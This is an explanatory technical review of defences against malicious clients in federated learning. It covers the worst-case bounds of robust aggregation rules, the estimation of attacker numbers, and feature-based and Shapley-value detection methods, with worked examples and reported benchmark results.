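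| Rule | Bound on $\kappa$ | 20 malicious | 40 malicious |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Median, geometric median | $4\big(\tfrac{n-f}{n-2f}\big)^2$ | 7.1 | 36 |
| Trimmed mean | $\tfrac{6f(n-f)}{(n-2f)^2}$ | 2.7 | 36 |
| Krum | $\tfrac{6(n-f)}{n-2f}$ | 8 | 18 |
| Limit for any rule | $\tfrac{f}{n-2f}$ | 0.33 | 2 |

These are worst-case bounds, so a lower number does not mean that a rule will do better in practice. Krum's bound never falls below 6, even with no attackers, because Krum keeps a single update and loses the benefit of averaging. Allouah and colleagues recover some of that benefit by first replacing each update with the average of its $n-f$ nearest neighbours. This lowers Krum's bound from 6.1 to 1.2 when two of 100 clients are malicious, but raises it from 8 to 18 when 20 are.

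All the formulas require an honest majority. If half the clients are malicious, they can behave exactly as honest clients with different data would, and the server cannot determine from the updates alone which half is honest.

The second requirement is that honest updates resemble one another, since the permitted error grows with their variance. Yin and colleagues assume the most favourable case, in which every client draws its examples from the same distribution. With $n$ clients, $N$ examples per client and a malicious share $a$, they show that no method can guarantee an error below the order of

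$$\frac{a}{\sqrt N}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}}$$

for strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with a single minimum. The trimmed mean achieves this rate, and so does the median when each client has enough examples. Leaving constants aside, 100 honest clients with 10,000 examples each give an error of 0.001, and making 10% of them malicious adds another 0.001. Recruiting more clients shrinks only the second term. The damage from attackers falls only if each client has more data, because honest updates then agree more closely and leave less room to hide.

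Blanchard and colleagues also assume that honest updates come from one distribution, and their theorem for Krum needs a strong signal too. Let $g$ be the true gradient and $\sigma_g$ the typical distance of an honest client's estimate from it. The theorem applies if

$$\lVert g\rVert>\sigma_g\sqrt{2\Big(n-f+\frac{f(n-f-2)+f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\Big)} .$$

Krum's average output then points broadly in the same direction as $g$. For 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, the square root is about 36, so the true gradient has to be about 36 times as long as the typical error in an honest estimate. Larger batches reduce the error, but the gradient shrinks towards zero as training converges, so the condition eventually fails. This is one reason the attack by Fang and colleagues could ruin Krum with 20 malicious clients out of 100 without contradicting the theorem.

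### How many attackers to assume

Krum and the trimmed mean need a value for $f$, which the server does not know. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, studied what happens when the assumed number $\hat f$ differs from the true number $f$. If $\hat f$ is too low, the error can be arbitrarily large: a trimmed mean that discards three values at each end still includes the fourth attacker's. If $\hat f$ is too high, the guarantee survives, but no rule can have a coefficient below

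$$\frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f}.$$

This error follows from the definition of $\kappa$. Suppose 16 clients are all honest, and nine send 0 while seven send 1. A rule built to tolerate seven attackers must return exactly 0, because the nine matching values have no variance and the definition then allows no deviation from their mean. The mean of all 16 values is 0.44. To protect the nine clients from seven attackers, the rule must also ignore seven honest clients whose data differ.

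Chen and colleagues measured the effect by training a CIFAR-10 classifier with 16 clients, using the trimmed mean to aggregate their updates. The table gives test accuracy in percent for very uneven data (Dirichlet parameter 0.1) and nearly even data (parameter 10).

| Assumed attackers | None present, uneven | None present, even | Four present, uneven | Four present, even |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
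| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

Underestimating the number of attackers by one ruined accuracy, even though the four attackers sent only random noise. Overestimating it lowered accuracy only slightly when the data were spread almost evenly across participants. When the data were uneven, assuming seven attackers when there were none lowered accuracy by 22 points. With uneven data and four assumed attackers, accuracy was higher when four attackers were present than when there were none, probably because trimming removed their noise instead of honest values.

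Sampling makes it harder to choose how many values to trim, because the number of malicious clients changes from round to round. In the simulation by Shrestha and Joshi, an average of two of the ten clients picked are malicious, so a server that trims two values at each end will often trim too few. Trimming four at each end, the most possible with ten clients, protects more rounds but discards eight of every ten values.

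### Learning the weights

Rules such as the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum give equal weight to everything they keep, which can leave some classes underrepresented when data are uneven. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026) propose FedLAW, which learns each client's weight during training. The weights add up to one, none may exceed a cap, and at most $s$ may be above zero.

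Each weight update takes two exchanges with the clients. The server first collects updates and makes a trial step with the current weights. It sends the trial model back, and each client returns its loss on that model and a new gradient. The server then computes

$$h_i=w_i+\beta\big(r\,\langle g_i,\bar g\rangle-\ell_i\big),$$

where $w_i$ is client $i$'s current weight, $g_i$ its first gradient, $\bar g$ the weighted mean of the new gradients, $\ell_i$ the reported loss, $r$ the learning rate and $\beta$ a step size. A client gains weight if its gradient agrees with the group's and loses weight if its loss is high. The server keeps the $s$ highest values, sets the others to zero and adjusts the rest to satisfy the cap. FedLAW thus comes close to detection, since a weight of zero excludes a client.

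Parsa and colleagues simulated 200 clients, 10% to 40% of them malicious. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in the hardest setting, where 40% of clients are malicious and each class has 90% of its images in one group of 20 clients. An inverse-gradient attacker reverses the direction of its update. Centred clipping limits each update's distance from a reference point rather than the update's length, and Bulyan selects updates with Krum before applying a rule based on the median.

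| Rule | Label flipping | Inverse gradient | *A Little Is Enough* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain averaging | 41.2 | 10.0 | 33.0 |
| Median | 44.9 | 34.1 | 10.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 43.5 | 38.2 | 10.0 |
| Krum | 16.0 | 17.0 | 10.0 |
| Geometric median | 42.1 | 10.0 | 22.1 |
| Centred clipping | 42.2 | 10.0 | 34.1 |
| Bulyan | 53.6 | 56.2 | 10.0 |
| FedLAW | 58.9 | 59.4 | 28.3 |

FedLAW is the most accurate method under the first two attacks. Some of the accuracy it still loses is unavoidable, because the malicious clients fill four whole groups and so hold about 93% of the images of four classes. Under *A Little Is Enough*, plain averaging beats FedLAW by almost five points. This attack still does harm, since accuracy under plain averaging was 66.5% with 10% malicious clients and half that with 40%, although Parsa and colleagues argue that it is weak because its updates stay close to the honest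 ones.

Krum fails here even though 80 malicious clients out of 200 is within its limit on the number of malicious clients. The honest clients' data differ too much for any one update to represent the others.

FedLAW's tests also relied on the true share of malicious clients, which a real server would not know. Parsa and colleagues used it to set $s$, though they suggest tuning $s$ when the share is unknown. They changed the weights only during the first 20 rounds, on the assumption that attacks start early. A client that behaved well for 20 rounds and then attacked would keep its weight unless the server resumed changing the weights, which requires more communication. Clients also report their own losses, but in a test on handwritten digits, malicious clients who reversed their updates and understated their losses still lost nearly all their weight by about round 28, instead of round 22.

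### The attacker who stays

The main objection to limiting influence is that the attacker remains in the system. In the five-client example, let M send (1, 1) instead of (−9, −8). The trimmed mean is still (1.67, 1.67), so M does as much damage as before with an update that looks ordinary. M's Krum score is now 3 and D's is still 13. Multi-Krum with $q=4$ therefore keeps M and drops D, the honest client with unusual data, and the result is (1.5, 2). M can do the same in every later round, and the rule does not make it any harder. The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) calls it vital to detect adversaries and exclude them from aggregation.

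Defenders of robust aggregation can reply that a limited push does not add up over the rounds. Suppose honest training moves a parameter $w$ towards its best value $w^*$ by a fraction $r$ of the remaining distance, while the attacker adds a steady push $rb$:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-r(w_t-w^*)+rb .$$

The parameter settles at $w^*+b$ because the honest clients pull it back harder the further the attacker drives it from $w^*$. Chen and colleagues prove a more general version for smooth losses whose gradient is zero only at the minimum. If the average squared distance between the honest clients' gradients and their mean is at most $G^2$, the loss ends within a fixed multiple of $\kappa G^2$ of its minimum, however long the attack lasts.

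Excluding updates also has drawbacks, because a rejected update contributes nothing even if it is honest. The screening rule tested by Shrestha and Joshi rejected 23% of honest updates when the data were very uneven. The trimmed mean, by contrast, discards D's value for the first parameter in the example but still uses its value for the second.

This reply is weaker against backdoors, because a small displacement can be enough for the attacker. The backdoor by Baruch and colleagues worked on nearly every triggered digit under both Krum and the trimmed mean. The reply also offers little to clients like D. Uneven data cause some error that further training does not remove, and the clients with unusual data bear most of it.

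## The case for detecting attackers by the geometry of features

To remove an attacker, the server needs a measurement that differs between malicious and honest models. Parameters are a poor choice because attacks such as *A Little Is Enough* keep every parameter within the honest range. Supporters of feature-based detection instead measure what a model does with its inputs. They argue that a classifier works by separating the classes in its embeddings. A model that has learned the task places cats and trucks in clearly different directions, while a damaged model separates them less clearly, even if its parameters look ordinary. Wu and colleagues also claim that poor separation reveals the damage earlier in training than accuracy does, and with fewer reference images.

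### From comparing updates to comparing embeddings

Early detection methods compared the updates themselves. *FLARE*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, describes two of them. Auror, by Shen and colleagues, filters out parameters that fall outside the distribution of the rest. FoolsGold, by Fung and colleagues, instead looks for updates that are too similar, to catch one attacker running several fake clients.

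Wang and colleagues object that two models with similar parameters can behave very differently. They cite Bagdasaryan and colleagues, whose attacker can make a malicious model misclassify chosen inputs while keeping it as close to the honest models as those models are to one another.

Small changes in parameters can add up to a large change in a feature. Suppose, as a simplification, that a feature is a weighted sum of 512 positive inputs of equal size. If an honest client's weights deviate from the mean independently, by about one standard deviation each, the deviations largely cancel and the feature moves by about $\sqrt{512}$, or 23 units. In the earlier example with 12 malicious clients out of 50, the attacker shifts each weight by only 0.34 standard deviations, but all in the same direction, so the feature moves by $0.34\times512$, or 174 units, almost eight times the typical honest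 deviation.

FLARE, which first appeared in 2022 and is unrelated to a 2025 reputation system of the same name, looks for such differences in the embeddings. The server feeds a handful of reference inputs, for example ten, through every local model and records the output of the penultimate layer, the last one before the model's answer. It then compares the embeddings from each pair of models using the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far two sets of points differ as a whole. Leaving aside small corrections for sample size, the measure is

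$$D_{ij}=\bar k_{ii}+\bar k_{jj}-2\,\bar k_{ij},$$

where $\bar k_{ij}$ is the average similarity between an embedding from model $i$ and one from model $j$. The similarity of two points is usually close to 1 when they are near each other and close to 0 when they are far apart. If embeddings have an average similarity of 0.6 within each model and 0.55 between the two models, the discrepancy is 0.1. If the similarity between the models falls to 0.2, the discrepancy rises to 0.8.

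FLARE gives each model a trust score that falls as its embeddings move away from those of the other models. The server uses these scores as weights in the average instead of applying a cut-off. In a demonstration with images of clothing, Wang and colleagues found that the embeddings of poisoned models were distributed differently from those of unpoisoned ones.

FLARE measures how much a model differs from the others, not how well it separates the classes, so it needs an honest majority, as the robust aggregation rules do. It also needs all models to share a starting point, because rotating all of a network's embeddings, with a matching change in its decision layer, would leave its answers unchanged but could make it look like an outlier. This is seldom a problem in federated learning, where clients start every round from the same global model.

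### How FedGraM scores a model

FedGraM, which Wu and colleagues published in May 2025, measures separation directly and scores each model without reference to the others. The server holds one reference image for each of the $K$ classes. It feeds these images through the representation layers of local model $i$ and gets $K$ embeddings, which here stand in for the class centres. It scales each embedding to length 1, so that only its direction counts, and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix $P_i$. Multiplying this matrix by its transpose gives the Gram matrix, which contains the cosine of the angle between every pair of embeddings:

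$$G_i=P_iP_i^{\top},\qquad (G_i)_{cc'}=\cos\theta_{cc'} .$$

The entries on the diagonal are always 1, because each embedding is at an angle of zero to itself. The model's score is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, called the Frobenius norm:

$$s_i=\lVert G_i\rVert_F=\sqrt{K+2\sum_{c<c'}\cos^2\theta_{cc'}} .$$

A high score means embeddings of different classes point in similar directions. The server removes the 30% of models with the highest scores and averages the rest.

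The table works this out for four models with three classes each.

| Arrangement of the three classes | Cosines | Sum under the root | Score |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Well separated | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 | 3.12 | 1.77 |
| Poorly separated | 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 | 6.88 | 2.62 |
| At right angles | 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 1.73 |
| As far apart as possible | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 4.5 | 2.12 |

The last two rows show that the norm is best when classes are at right angles, not when they are as far apart as possible. Three directions are furthest apart at 120 degrees from one another, which gives cosines of −0.5. Squaring removes the minus sign, so this arrangement scores worse than three classes at right angles, and worse than the first model too.

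This probably makes little difference in the published tests. With ten classes, the most widely separated arrangement scores 3.33 and right angles score 3.16, while a model that gave all ten images the same direction would score 10. The tests also use residual networks, which usually set negative values to zero just before computing the embedding. Cosines between such embeddings cannot be negative, so right angles are the widest possible separation.

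A more important limit is that the score uses neither the labels nor the decision layers, so a model that separated all ten classes but mislabeled every one would get an excellent score. Label flipping is therefore hard to detect, because it only renames the classes. FedGraM reached 71.7% accuracy under label flipping on CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet parameter of 1, but the attack does so little damage in that setting that we can't tell from the accuracy whether FedGraM detected it.

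### Why separation might show damage sooner

Wu and colleagues start from the idea that malicious models are those that make the global model perform worse on new data. Measuring this reliably through accuracy would require a large data set on the server, which they consider impractical for privacy reasons. With only ten images, the measured accuracy can only be a multiple of 10%. Even with 100 images, the measured accuracy of a model whose true accuracy is 20% has a standard error of four percentage points. Early in training, when all models are poor, the differences between them can easily be smaller than that.

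Ten images give 45 pairwise angles between their embeddings, and each angle varies continuously. A model's embeddings can begin to spread out while it still misclassifies all ten images, so the Gram matrix can show progress when accuracy does not.

Wu and colleagues stopped a simulation in its fifth round and ranked the local models by Gram norm and by accuracy. The simulation used uneven CIFAR-10 data (Dirichlet parameter 0.2), plain averaging and the Min-Sum attack. The Gram norm distinguished the malicious models better with ten images than accuracy did with 100. This is more an illustration than a test, because it covers only one round and one attack, which makes malicious updates point away from the honest mean.

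### FedGraM against a direct test of accuracy

Wu and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing FedGraM with RONI ("reject on negative impact") in complete training runs. RONI tests accuracy directly. The server computes the global model with and without each local model, compares the two versions on reference data, and rejects the local models that raise the error most.

The simulations used the same design as the earlier comparison of attacks, with 50 of 500 clients sampled per round, and trained a small residual network for 2,000 rounds. The table gives the highest CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) reached during training for three shares of malicious clients, with a Dirichlet parameter of 1.

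| Attack | RONI, 5% | RONI, 10% | RONI, 15% | FedGraM, 5% | FedGraM, 10% | FedGraM, 15% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| *A Little Is Enough* | 72.84 | 67.87 | 62.37 | 73.91 | 72.47 | 72.57 |
| Fang, designed for the trimmed mean | 74.21 | 74.40 | 70.36 | 74.16 | 73.72 | 73.94 |
| Min-Max | 70.61 | 64.67 | 48.52 | 72.98 | 72.72 | 73.06 |
| Min-Sum | 69.03 | 25.07 | 19.60 | 73.29 | 71.26 | 63.26 |

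With 10% malicious clients, FedGraM beats RONI by 4.6 points under *A Little Is Enough* and is slightly behind it under the Fang attack. The largest gap is under Min-Sum, where RONI fails almost completely. One likely reason is that each of the 50 sampled models has a weight of only 1/50, so leaving one out barely changes the global model, especially when the other malicious models remain in the average. FedGraM avoids this problem because it examines each model separately. The two methods therefore differ both in what they measure (angles or accuracy) and in what they measure it on (single models or averages), and the comparison does not show how much each difference contributes.

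Wu and colleagues' own results contradict their claim that the share of malicious clients does not affect FedGraM's performance. Under the Min-Sum attack, accuracy dropped by eight points when the share rose from 10% to 15%. Over the same range, accuracy under the Fang attack on SVHN, a data set of photographed house numbers, fell from 93.6% to 84.6%. That was below the trimmed mean's 86.6%, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge it as a weakness. FedGraM probably ranked some malicious models above honest ones. It is unlikely to have removed too few models, because it removes 15 per round, and with 15% malicious clients an average round contains 7.5 malicious ones.

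### FedGraM against other defences

A server's operator does not know which attack to expect, so a defence's worst result matters more than its best. The next table gives each defence's lowest accuracy across the seven untargeted attacks, again with 10% malicious clients and a Dirichlet parameter of 1. FLAME and FedRoLA need no reference data. FLAME groups updates by the angles between them, limits their length and adds noise. FedRoLA compares selected layers of each update with the same layers of the global model and of the other clients' updates.

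| Defence | What it examines | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trimmed mean | Each parameter | 57.3 | 86.4 | 17.8 |
| Multi-Krum | Distances between updates | 15.3 | 19.6 | 1.7 |
| RONI | Accuracy on reference data | 23.3 | 19.6 | 3.5 |
| FLAME | Angles between updates | 70.0 | 92.0 | 29.6 |
| FedRoLA | Angles between layers of updates | 63.4 | 88.4 | 21.9 |
| FedGraM | Angles between classes in the embeddings | 71.3 | 91.3 | 43.4 |

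FLAME is about as reliable as FedGraM on the two ten-class data sets, so these results do not show that a server needs to examine features. On CIFAR-10, FedRoLA beats FedGraM by one to three points under *A Little Is Enough*, Min-Max and Min-Sum. FedRoLA's poor worst case comes from MPAF, the attack by fake clients without data, where it reaches 63.4% and FedGraM reaches 73.4%.

The case for features is much stronger on CIFAR-100, where FedGraM's worst result is 14 points above FLAME's. The larger number of classes may help, since 100 reference images provide 4,950 angles, while 10 provide only 45. FedGraM was also competitive in a simulation with a larger network and 50 clients that all took part in every round, which resembled a group of organisations more than a population of phones. On CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet parameter of 1, it came within two points of the best method under each of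 four attacks but was never the best.

Wu and colleagues also tested FedGraM on two backdoor attacks, which they had not designed it to stop. In the CIFAR-10 test described earlier, the distributed backdoor succeeded on 4.4% of triggered images under FedGraM, about half its rate under the trimmed mean. The two defences were about equal against the other attack, ordinary scaling. Wu and colleagues suspect that enlarging the update also disturbs the embeddings of images without the trigger. If so, FedGraM would have less to detect in a backdoor update of normal size.

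### What the fixed quota costs

FedGraM removes 30% of the models whether or not anyone is attacking. In the main simulation, the server receives 50 models per round and removes 15, but on average only five are malicious. Even if FedGraM ranked the models perfectly, it would reject ten of the 45 honest ones, a false positive rate of 22%.

Without an attack, FedGraM's accuracy during training stayed close to that of plain averaging. Wu and colleagues explain that removing models is like sampling fewer clients, which has little effect on accuracy. But the two differ because sampling leaves clients out at random, while FedGraM leaves out those whose models separate the classes least. If these are the same honest clients every time, the global model may never learn from their data, and the average accuracy over all test images may not reveal the problem.

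Wu and colleagues chose the 30% quota after observing where malicious models ranked under *A Little Is Enough* on CIFAR-10, one of the combinations they then used to test the defence. They also tried 20% and 40%. On CIFAR-100 under Min-Sum, accuracy was 40.7% with a 20% quota, 43.6% with 30% and 40.6% with 40%. On CIFAR-10 under the same attack, 20% did better than 30%, with 72.6% accuracy against 71.3%. A server that did not know the attack could not have predicted which quota would work best, though a poor choice lowered accuracy by only a few points. The defence fails more seriously when the reference images do not cover all classes, or when an attacker trains a model specifically to pass the test.

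### Activations from several layers

FedGraM examines the activations (outputs) of one layer and ignores the model's parameters. In *Two Heads Are Better than One*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025) combine evidence from activations and parameters in a defence called GeminiGuard. They argue that the two kinds of evidence fail in different situations. In their preliminary measurements with data spread evenly across participants, the activations of two honest models were usually closer together than those of an honest and a malicious model. Uneven data narrowed the gap but generally did not close it.

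GeminiGuard first filters clients by their model parameters. For each client, the server combines the model's weights with two totals, the sum of its cosine similarities to all other models and the sum of its distances from them. It then clusters the clients with K-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of several centres, and chooses the number of clusters that gives the clearest grouping. It drops every client whose distance from the nearest centre exceeds a threshold, but Lyu and colleagues don't give the threshold's value. This step catches isolated outliers, but malicious clients that all send the same update could form their own tight cluster and pass.

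The second step resembles FLARE but uses more layers. The server feeds 50 reference inputs through each remaining model, records the activations of its hidden layers and computes the maximum mean discrepancy between every pair of models. If $D_i$ is client $i$'s average discrepancy from the others, its weight in the new global model is

$$S_i=\frac{e^{1/(\tau D_i)}}{\sum_k e^{1/(\tau D_k)}},$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights react. There is no cut-off here, but the formula can come close to one. With $\tau=1$ and average discrepancies of 0.5 for an honest model and 1 for a malicious one, the honest model gets 2.7 times the weight. If the discrepancies are 0.1 and 0.2, the ratio between them is the same but the honest model gets 148 times the weight. The choice of $\tau$ therefore determines whether the server merely trusts a model less or practically excludes it.

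Lyu and colleagues simulated 100 clients, 20% of them malicious, and sampled ten per round. They used three image data sets and one of tweets labelled by sentiment, and made the data uneven in five ways, one of which gave each client only two classes. In that setting on CIFAR-10, plain averaging reached 63.2% accuracy without an attack, and GeminiGuard reached between 62.5% and 62.9% under three untargeted attacks. Some results under attack were up to about two points higher than the corresponding result without one, so small differences between the reported results mean little.

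The methods differ more clearly in the backdoor results. The IBA attack plants hard-to-remove backdoors with inconspicuous triggers, and the next table gives its success rate on triggered CIFAR-10 images.

| Defence | Even data | Dirichlet | Two classes per client |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FLARE | 8.5 | 18.8 | 15.0 |
| GeminiGuard, penultimate layer only | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| GeminiGuard, last two hidden layers | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
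| GeminiGuard, last three hidden layers | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Three of FLARE's inventors worked on GeminiGuard, so an unfair implementation of FLARE is less likely than usual. GeminiGuard still does far better than FLARE when both use only features from the penultimate layer, so the additional layers account for only a small part of the improvement. Most of the gain must come from GeminiGuard's filter on parameters and its different formula for the weights. This supports combining parameters with features more than relying on features alone.

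GeminiGuard compares models with one another instead of checking whether their predictions are correct, so its reference data needs no labels. When CIFAR-100 images replaced the CIFAR-10 reference images, the backdoor's success rate rose only slightly and stayed below 1% in every setting.

### Models with a frozen backbone

Clients increasingly start from a large pre-trained network, called the backbone, and train only a few small layers on top of it. If they leave the backbone unchanged, or frozen, all clients compute the same features from the same input, so a separation test on those features would give every client an identical score. *FedRACE* (Yan, Yang and Du, NeurIPS 2025) proposes a defence for this case.

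In FedRACE, as described in slides by Du, Yan and Yang, the model has a frozen backbone such as CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. It is followed by a projection layer, which turns the backbone's features into smaller embeddings, and a decision layer. Clients first train the decision layer to classify, then the projection layer with a triplet loss. This loss compares two examples of one class with one of another, and falls as the embeddings of the first two move closer together and the third moves away. FedRACE therefore makes class separation a goal of training, whereas FedGraM only measures it.

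To find malicious clients, the server applies each client's decision layer to a shared set of vectors that represent the classes. If the layer gives the correct class $c$ a probability of $\hat y_c$, the basic measure of error is the deviance

$$-2\log\hat y_c .$$

A probability of 0.9 gives a deviance of 0.21, and a probability of 0.1 gives 4.61. The server combines these values over all classes into one statistic per client. A high value means that the client's decision layer does not match the shared representation of the classes. Unlike the Gram norm, this statistic depends on which label each class has, so a client that swaps two labels should get a high value even if its embeddings separate the classes perfectly.

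FedRACE also has no fixed quota of clients to flag. The server sorts the clients by their statistic and considers every point where it could split the list into honest and malicious clients. For each split, it estimates the mean of both groups and the spread, and it chooses the split with the lowest upper bound on the misclassification rate. It repeats the procedure on random subsets and marks a client as malicious if more than half of the repetitions flag it.

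Yan and colleagues report a best-case true positive rate (the share of malicious clients detected) of 99.3% and a false positive rate below 1.2%. They tested the method on three image datasets, CIFAR-100, Food-101 and Tiny ImageNet. The false positive rate is far below the 22% or more that FedGraM's quota causes in its main simulation, which shows how many false positives a threshold that adapts to the data can avoid. Part of the difference may come from the backbone, since good features that nobody can alter should make honest clients easier to recognise.

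Du and colleagues report global model accuracy of 76–77% on CIFAR-100 and 56–57% on Food-101, higher than with any competing defence. Backdoors succeeded on up to 40% of triggered inputs under some competing defences, including FedRoLA. It is less clear why the deviance should reveal a backdoor than why it reveals swapped labels. A decision layer that classifies all clean class vectors correctly would have a low deviance, so detection depends on backdoor training having side effects on ordinary classes.

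### Class centres that the clients send

In the methods above, the server computes features from the models it receives. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *PPFPL*, have the clients send prototypes in place of model updates. Each client $m$ sends the mean embedding $\mu_{m,c}$ of its own examples of class $c$. Without a defence, the server would average these into a global prototype for each class,

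$$\mu_c=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\mu_{m,c},$$

and return the result to the clients, which train their own models to bring their class centres closer to the global ones.

Prototypes are attractive mainly because they do not depend on how common a class is. A client whose data are 35% suns and one whose data are 5% suns both send one mean for "sun". This removes much of the variation that makes honest updates hard to compare when the class mix is uneven. Zhang and colleagues argue that it also removes the effect of an attacker who changes the mix of labels, leaving only the effect of altered features.

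Wrong labels can still move a prototype. In the earlier graph-paper example, the centre for cats was at (2, 4) and the centre for trucks was at (10, 10). A client that labels equal numbers of cats and trucks as "cat" would send (6, 7) as its cat prototype. That is 5 units from the honest cat centre, while the centres for cats and dogs are 3 units apart.

PPFPL uses cosine similarity to reduce the influence of suspicious prototypes. That would do little in this example, because the angle between the false prototype and the honest one is only 14 degrees (a cosine of 0.97). Embeddings with hundreds of numbers usually leave more room for classes to differ in direction, but the example shows that a test based on angles can miss a large change in position.

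Prototypes can also reveal private data, since a known attack reconstructs training examples from them. PPFPL therefore encrypts them with a scheme that allows addition and multiplication without decryption. One server aggregates the prototypes and a second helps verify them, and the protection holds only if the two do not collude. Zhang and colleagues designed the system for small groups of large organisations, to defend against attackers who alter their training data. They report that it resists these attacks in experiments with uneven data. A Byzantine client is harder to defend against because it can submit any vector as a class centre.

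## The case for detecting attackers by their contribution

An attacker can make its update resemble honest ones in length, direction or features, but an untargeted attack works only if it makes the global model worse. Contribution-based detection therefore measures that effect directly. The server builds models with and without a client's update, tests them on reference data and marks as suspect any client whose update lowers the score. Sun, Li and colleagues argue in *ShapleyFL* that such a measure evaluates clients fairly whatever the type of model or attack.

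Unlike Krum and the median, this approach could in principle work even when most clients are malicious, because it compares models' predictions with the correct answers on reference data instead of comparing models with one another.

### Three measures of contribution

The simplest measure is the accuracy or loss of a client's local model, tested on its own. *A Survey of Federated Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Soltani, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes Refiner, a system in which randomly selected validators accept a local model only if its loss on validation data is below a threshold. Measuring a model this way takes one test per client but doesn't show what the client adds to the others' work. For example, a local model that recognises only two of ten equally common classes gets at most 20% of test images right, even if its client is the only one with data on those two classes.

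A client's leave-one-out value is the score of the full model minus the score of a model built without that client's update. If $N$ is the set of all clients and $v(S)$ is the score of a model built from the updates of a group $S$, client $i$'s leave-one-out value is $v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})$. RONI, a baseline in the tests of FedGraM, relies on this difference.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in the 1950s, considers smaller groups as well. Suppose the clients join one at a time in a random order, and the score changes whenever one joins. A client's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders. For $n$ clients,

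$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ join before client $i$. The clients' values add up to the total improvement, $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$, and a client that never changes the score gets zero.

For example, two honest clients, A and B, might train a model with an attacker, M. The initial model scores 10%. A or B alone raises the score to 60%, while M alone leaves it at 10%. A and B together reach 80%, A or B with M reaches 40%, and all three reach 65%. The table shows how many percentage points each client adds in each of the six orders.

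| Order of joining | A | B | M |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A, B, M | +50 | +20 | −15 |
| A, M, B | +50 | +25 | −20 |
| B, A, M | +20 | +50 | −15 |
| B, M, A | +25 | +50 | −20 |
| M, A, B | +30 | +25 | 0 |
| M, B, A | +25 | +30 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 33.3 | 33.3 | −11.7 |

M's leave-one-out value is 65 − 80, or −15. Its Shapley value is closer to zero because M does no visible damage when it joins first, while the model is still at chance accuracy. All three measures single out M in this example.

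### Attackers who hide one another

Leave-one-out fails if attackers duplicate each other's work. If a second attacker, Q, joins the example and either attacker alone does the full damage, the score with all four clients is still 65%. Removing either M or Q leaves the score at 65%, because the other attacker is still there. Both get a leave-one-out value of zero, so a server that rejects only clients with negative values would keep them both.

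The Shapley value also counts the orders in which M joins before Q and does the damage first. Averaged over all 24 orders, M and Q get −4.6 each, while A and B get 32.1 each. The two attackers share the blame, but their combined value of −9.2 is smaller in size than the −11.7 that M had alone. In many orders an attacker joins before the honest clients, and the harm then reduces the gains credited to A and B. With more such attackers, each one's value would move closer to zero. A server should therefore look for a gap between clients' values instead of a negative value.

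### What the Shapley value costs

The exact calculation requires a score for every possible group of clients. Ten clients form 1,024 groups, counting the empty one, and 50 clients form about $10^{15}$. In the strictest version, the server must also train a separate model from scratch for each group.

Wang, Rausch and colleagues proposed a cheaper version in 2020, the federated Shapley value, which Soltani and colleagues describe in their survey. It avoids retraining by using the local models that the clients have already sent. ShapleyFL uses the same idea. With equal weights, it amounts to scoring a group $S$ in round $t$ by

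$$v_t(S)=\text{score}\Big(w_t+\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k\in S}\Delta_k\Big),$$

and the server calculates Shapley values from these scores for the clients in that round. The federated Shapley value then combines them over all rounds. A client that the server doesn't pick gets zero for the round, so two clients with identical data can end up with different totals. ShapleyFL instead leaves an absent client's running score unchanged.

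The number of groups still doubles with every client added to the round, so in most methods the server draws a random sample of orders and averages each client's changes over that sample. With 50 clients, 100 orders take about 5,000 tests per round. Pairing each order with its reverse can reduce the error. In the example, A adds 50 points in the order A, B, M and 25 in the order M, B, A. Their average, 37.5, is closer to the true value of 33.3 than either number is.

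Sun and colleagues save further work by estimating the difference between two clients' values directly, which is enough to rank them:

$$\phi_A-\phi_M=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{A,M\}}\frac{v(S\cup\{A\})-v(S\cup\{M\})}{\binom{n-2}{|S|}} .$$

In the three-client example, the only groups without A and M are the empty group and B alone. The difference between A's and M's values is therefore [(60 − 10) + (80 − 40)] / 2, or 45 points, which matches 33.3 − (−11.7). Sun and colleagues argue that such differences vary less from sample to sample than the values themselves.

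### SPACE and Ripple Shapley

*SPACE* (Chen, Chen and colleagues) reduces the computation by comparing class centres instead of testing whole models. Each client trains a local model once. The server uses its reference data to train a single network that imitates all the local models, and sends this network to the clients. Each client runs its own data through the network and returns one centre per class. To score a group, the server averages the group's centres for each class and checks whether the average points in the same direction as the server's own centre for that class. Scoring a group then takes a few vector comparisons, however large the reference data set is.

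In a simulation on CIFAR-10 with five clients, Chen and colleagues compared SPACE's values with the exact values, which they computed by retraining a model for every group of clients. The correlation was 0.96 when some clients had wrong labels on half their data, and 0.93 when some clients lacked certain classes. SPACE took 295 seconds. A method that sampled orderings of the clients and retrained the models took 4,950 seconds and reached correlations of 0.96 and 0.89.

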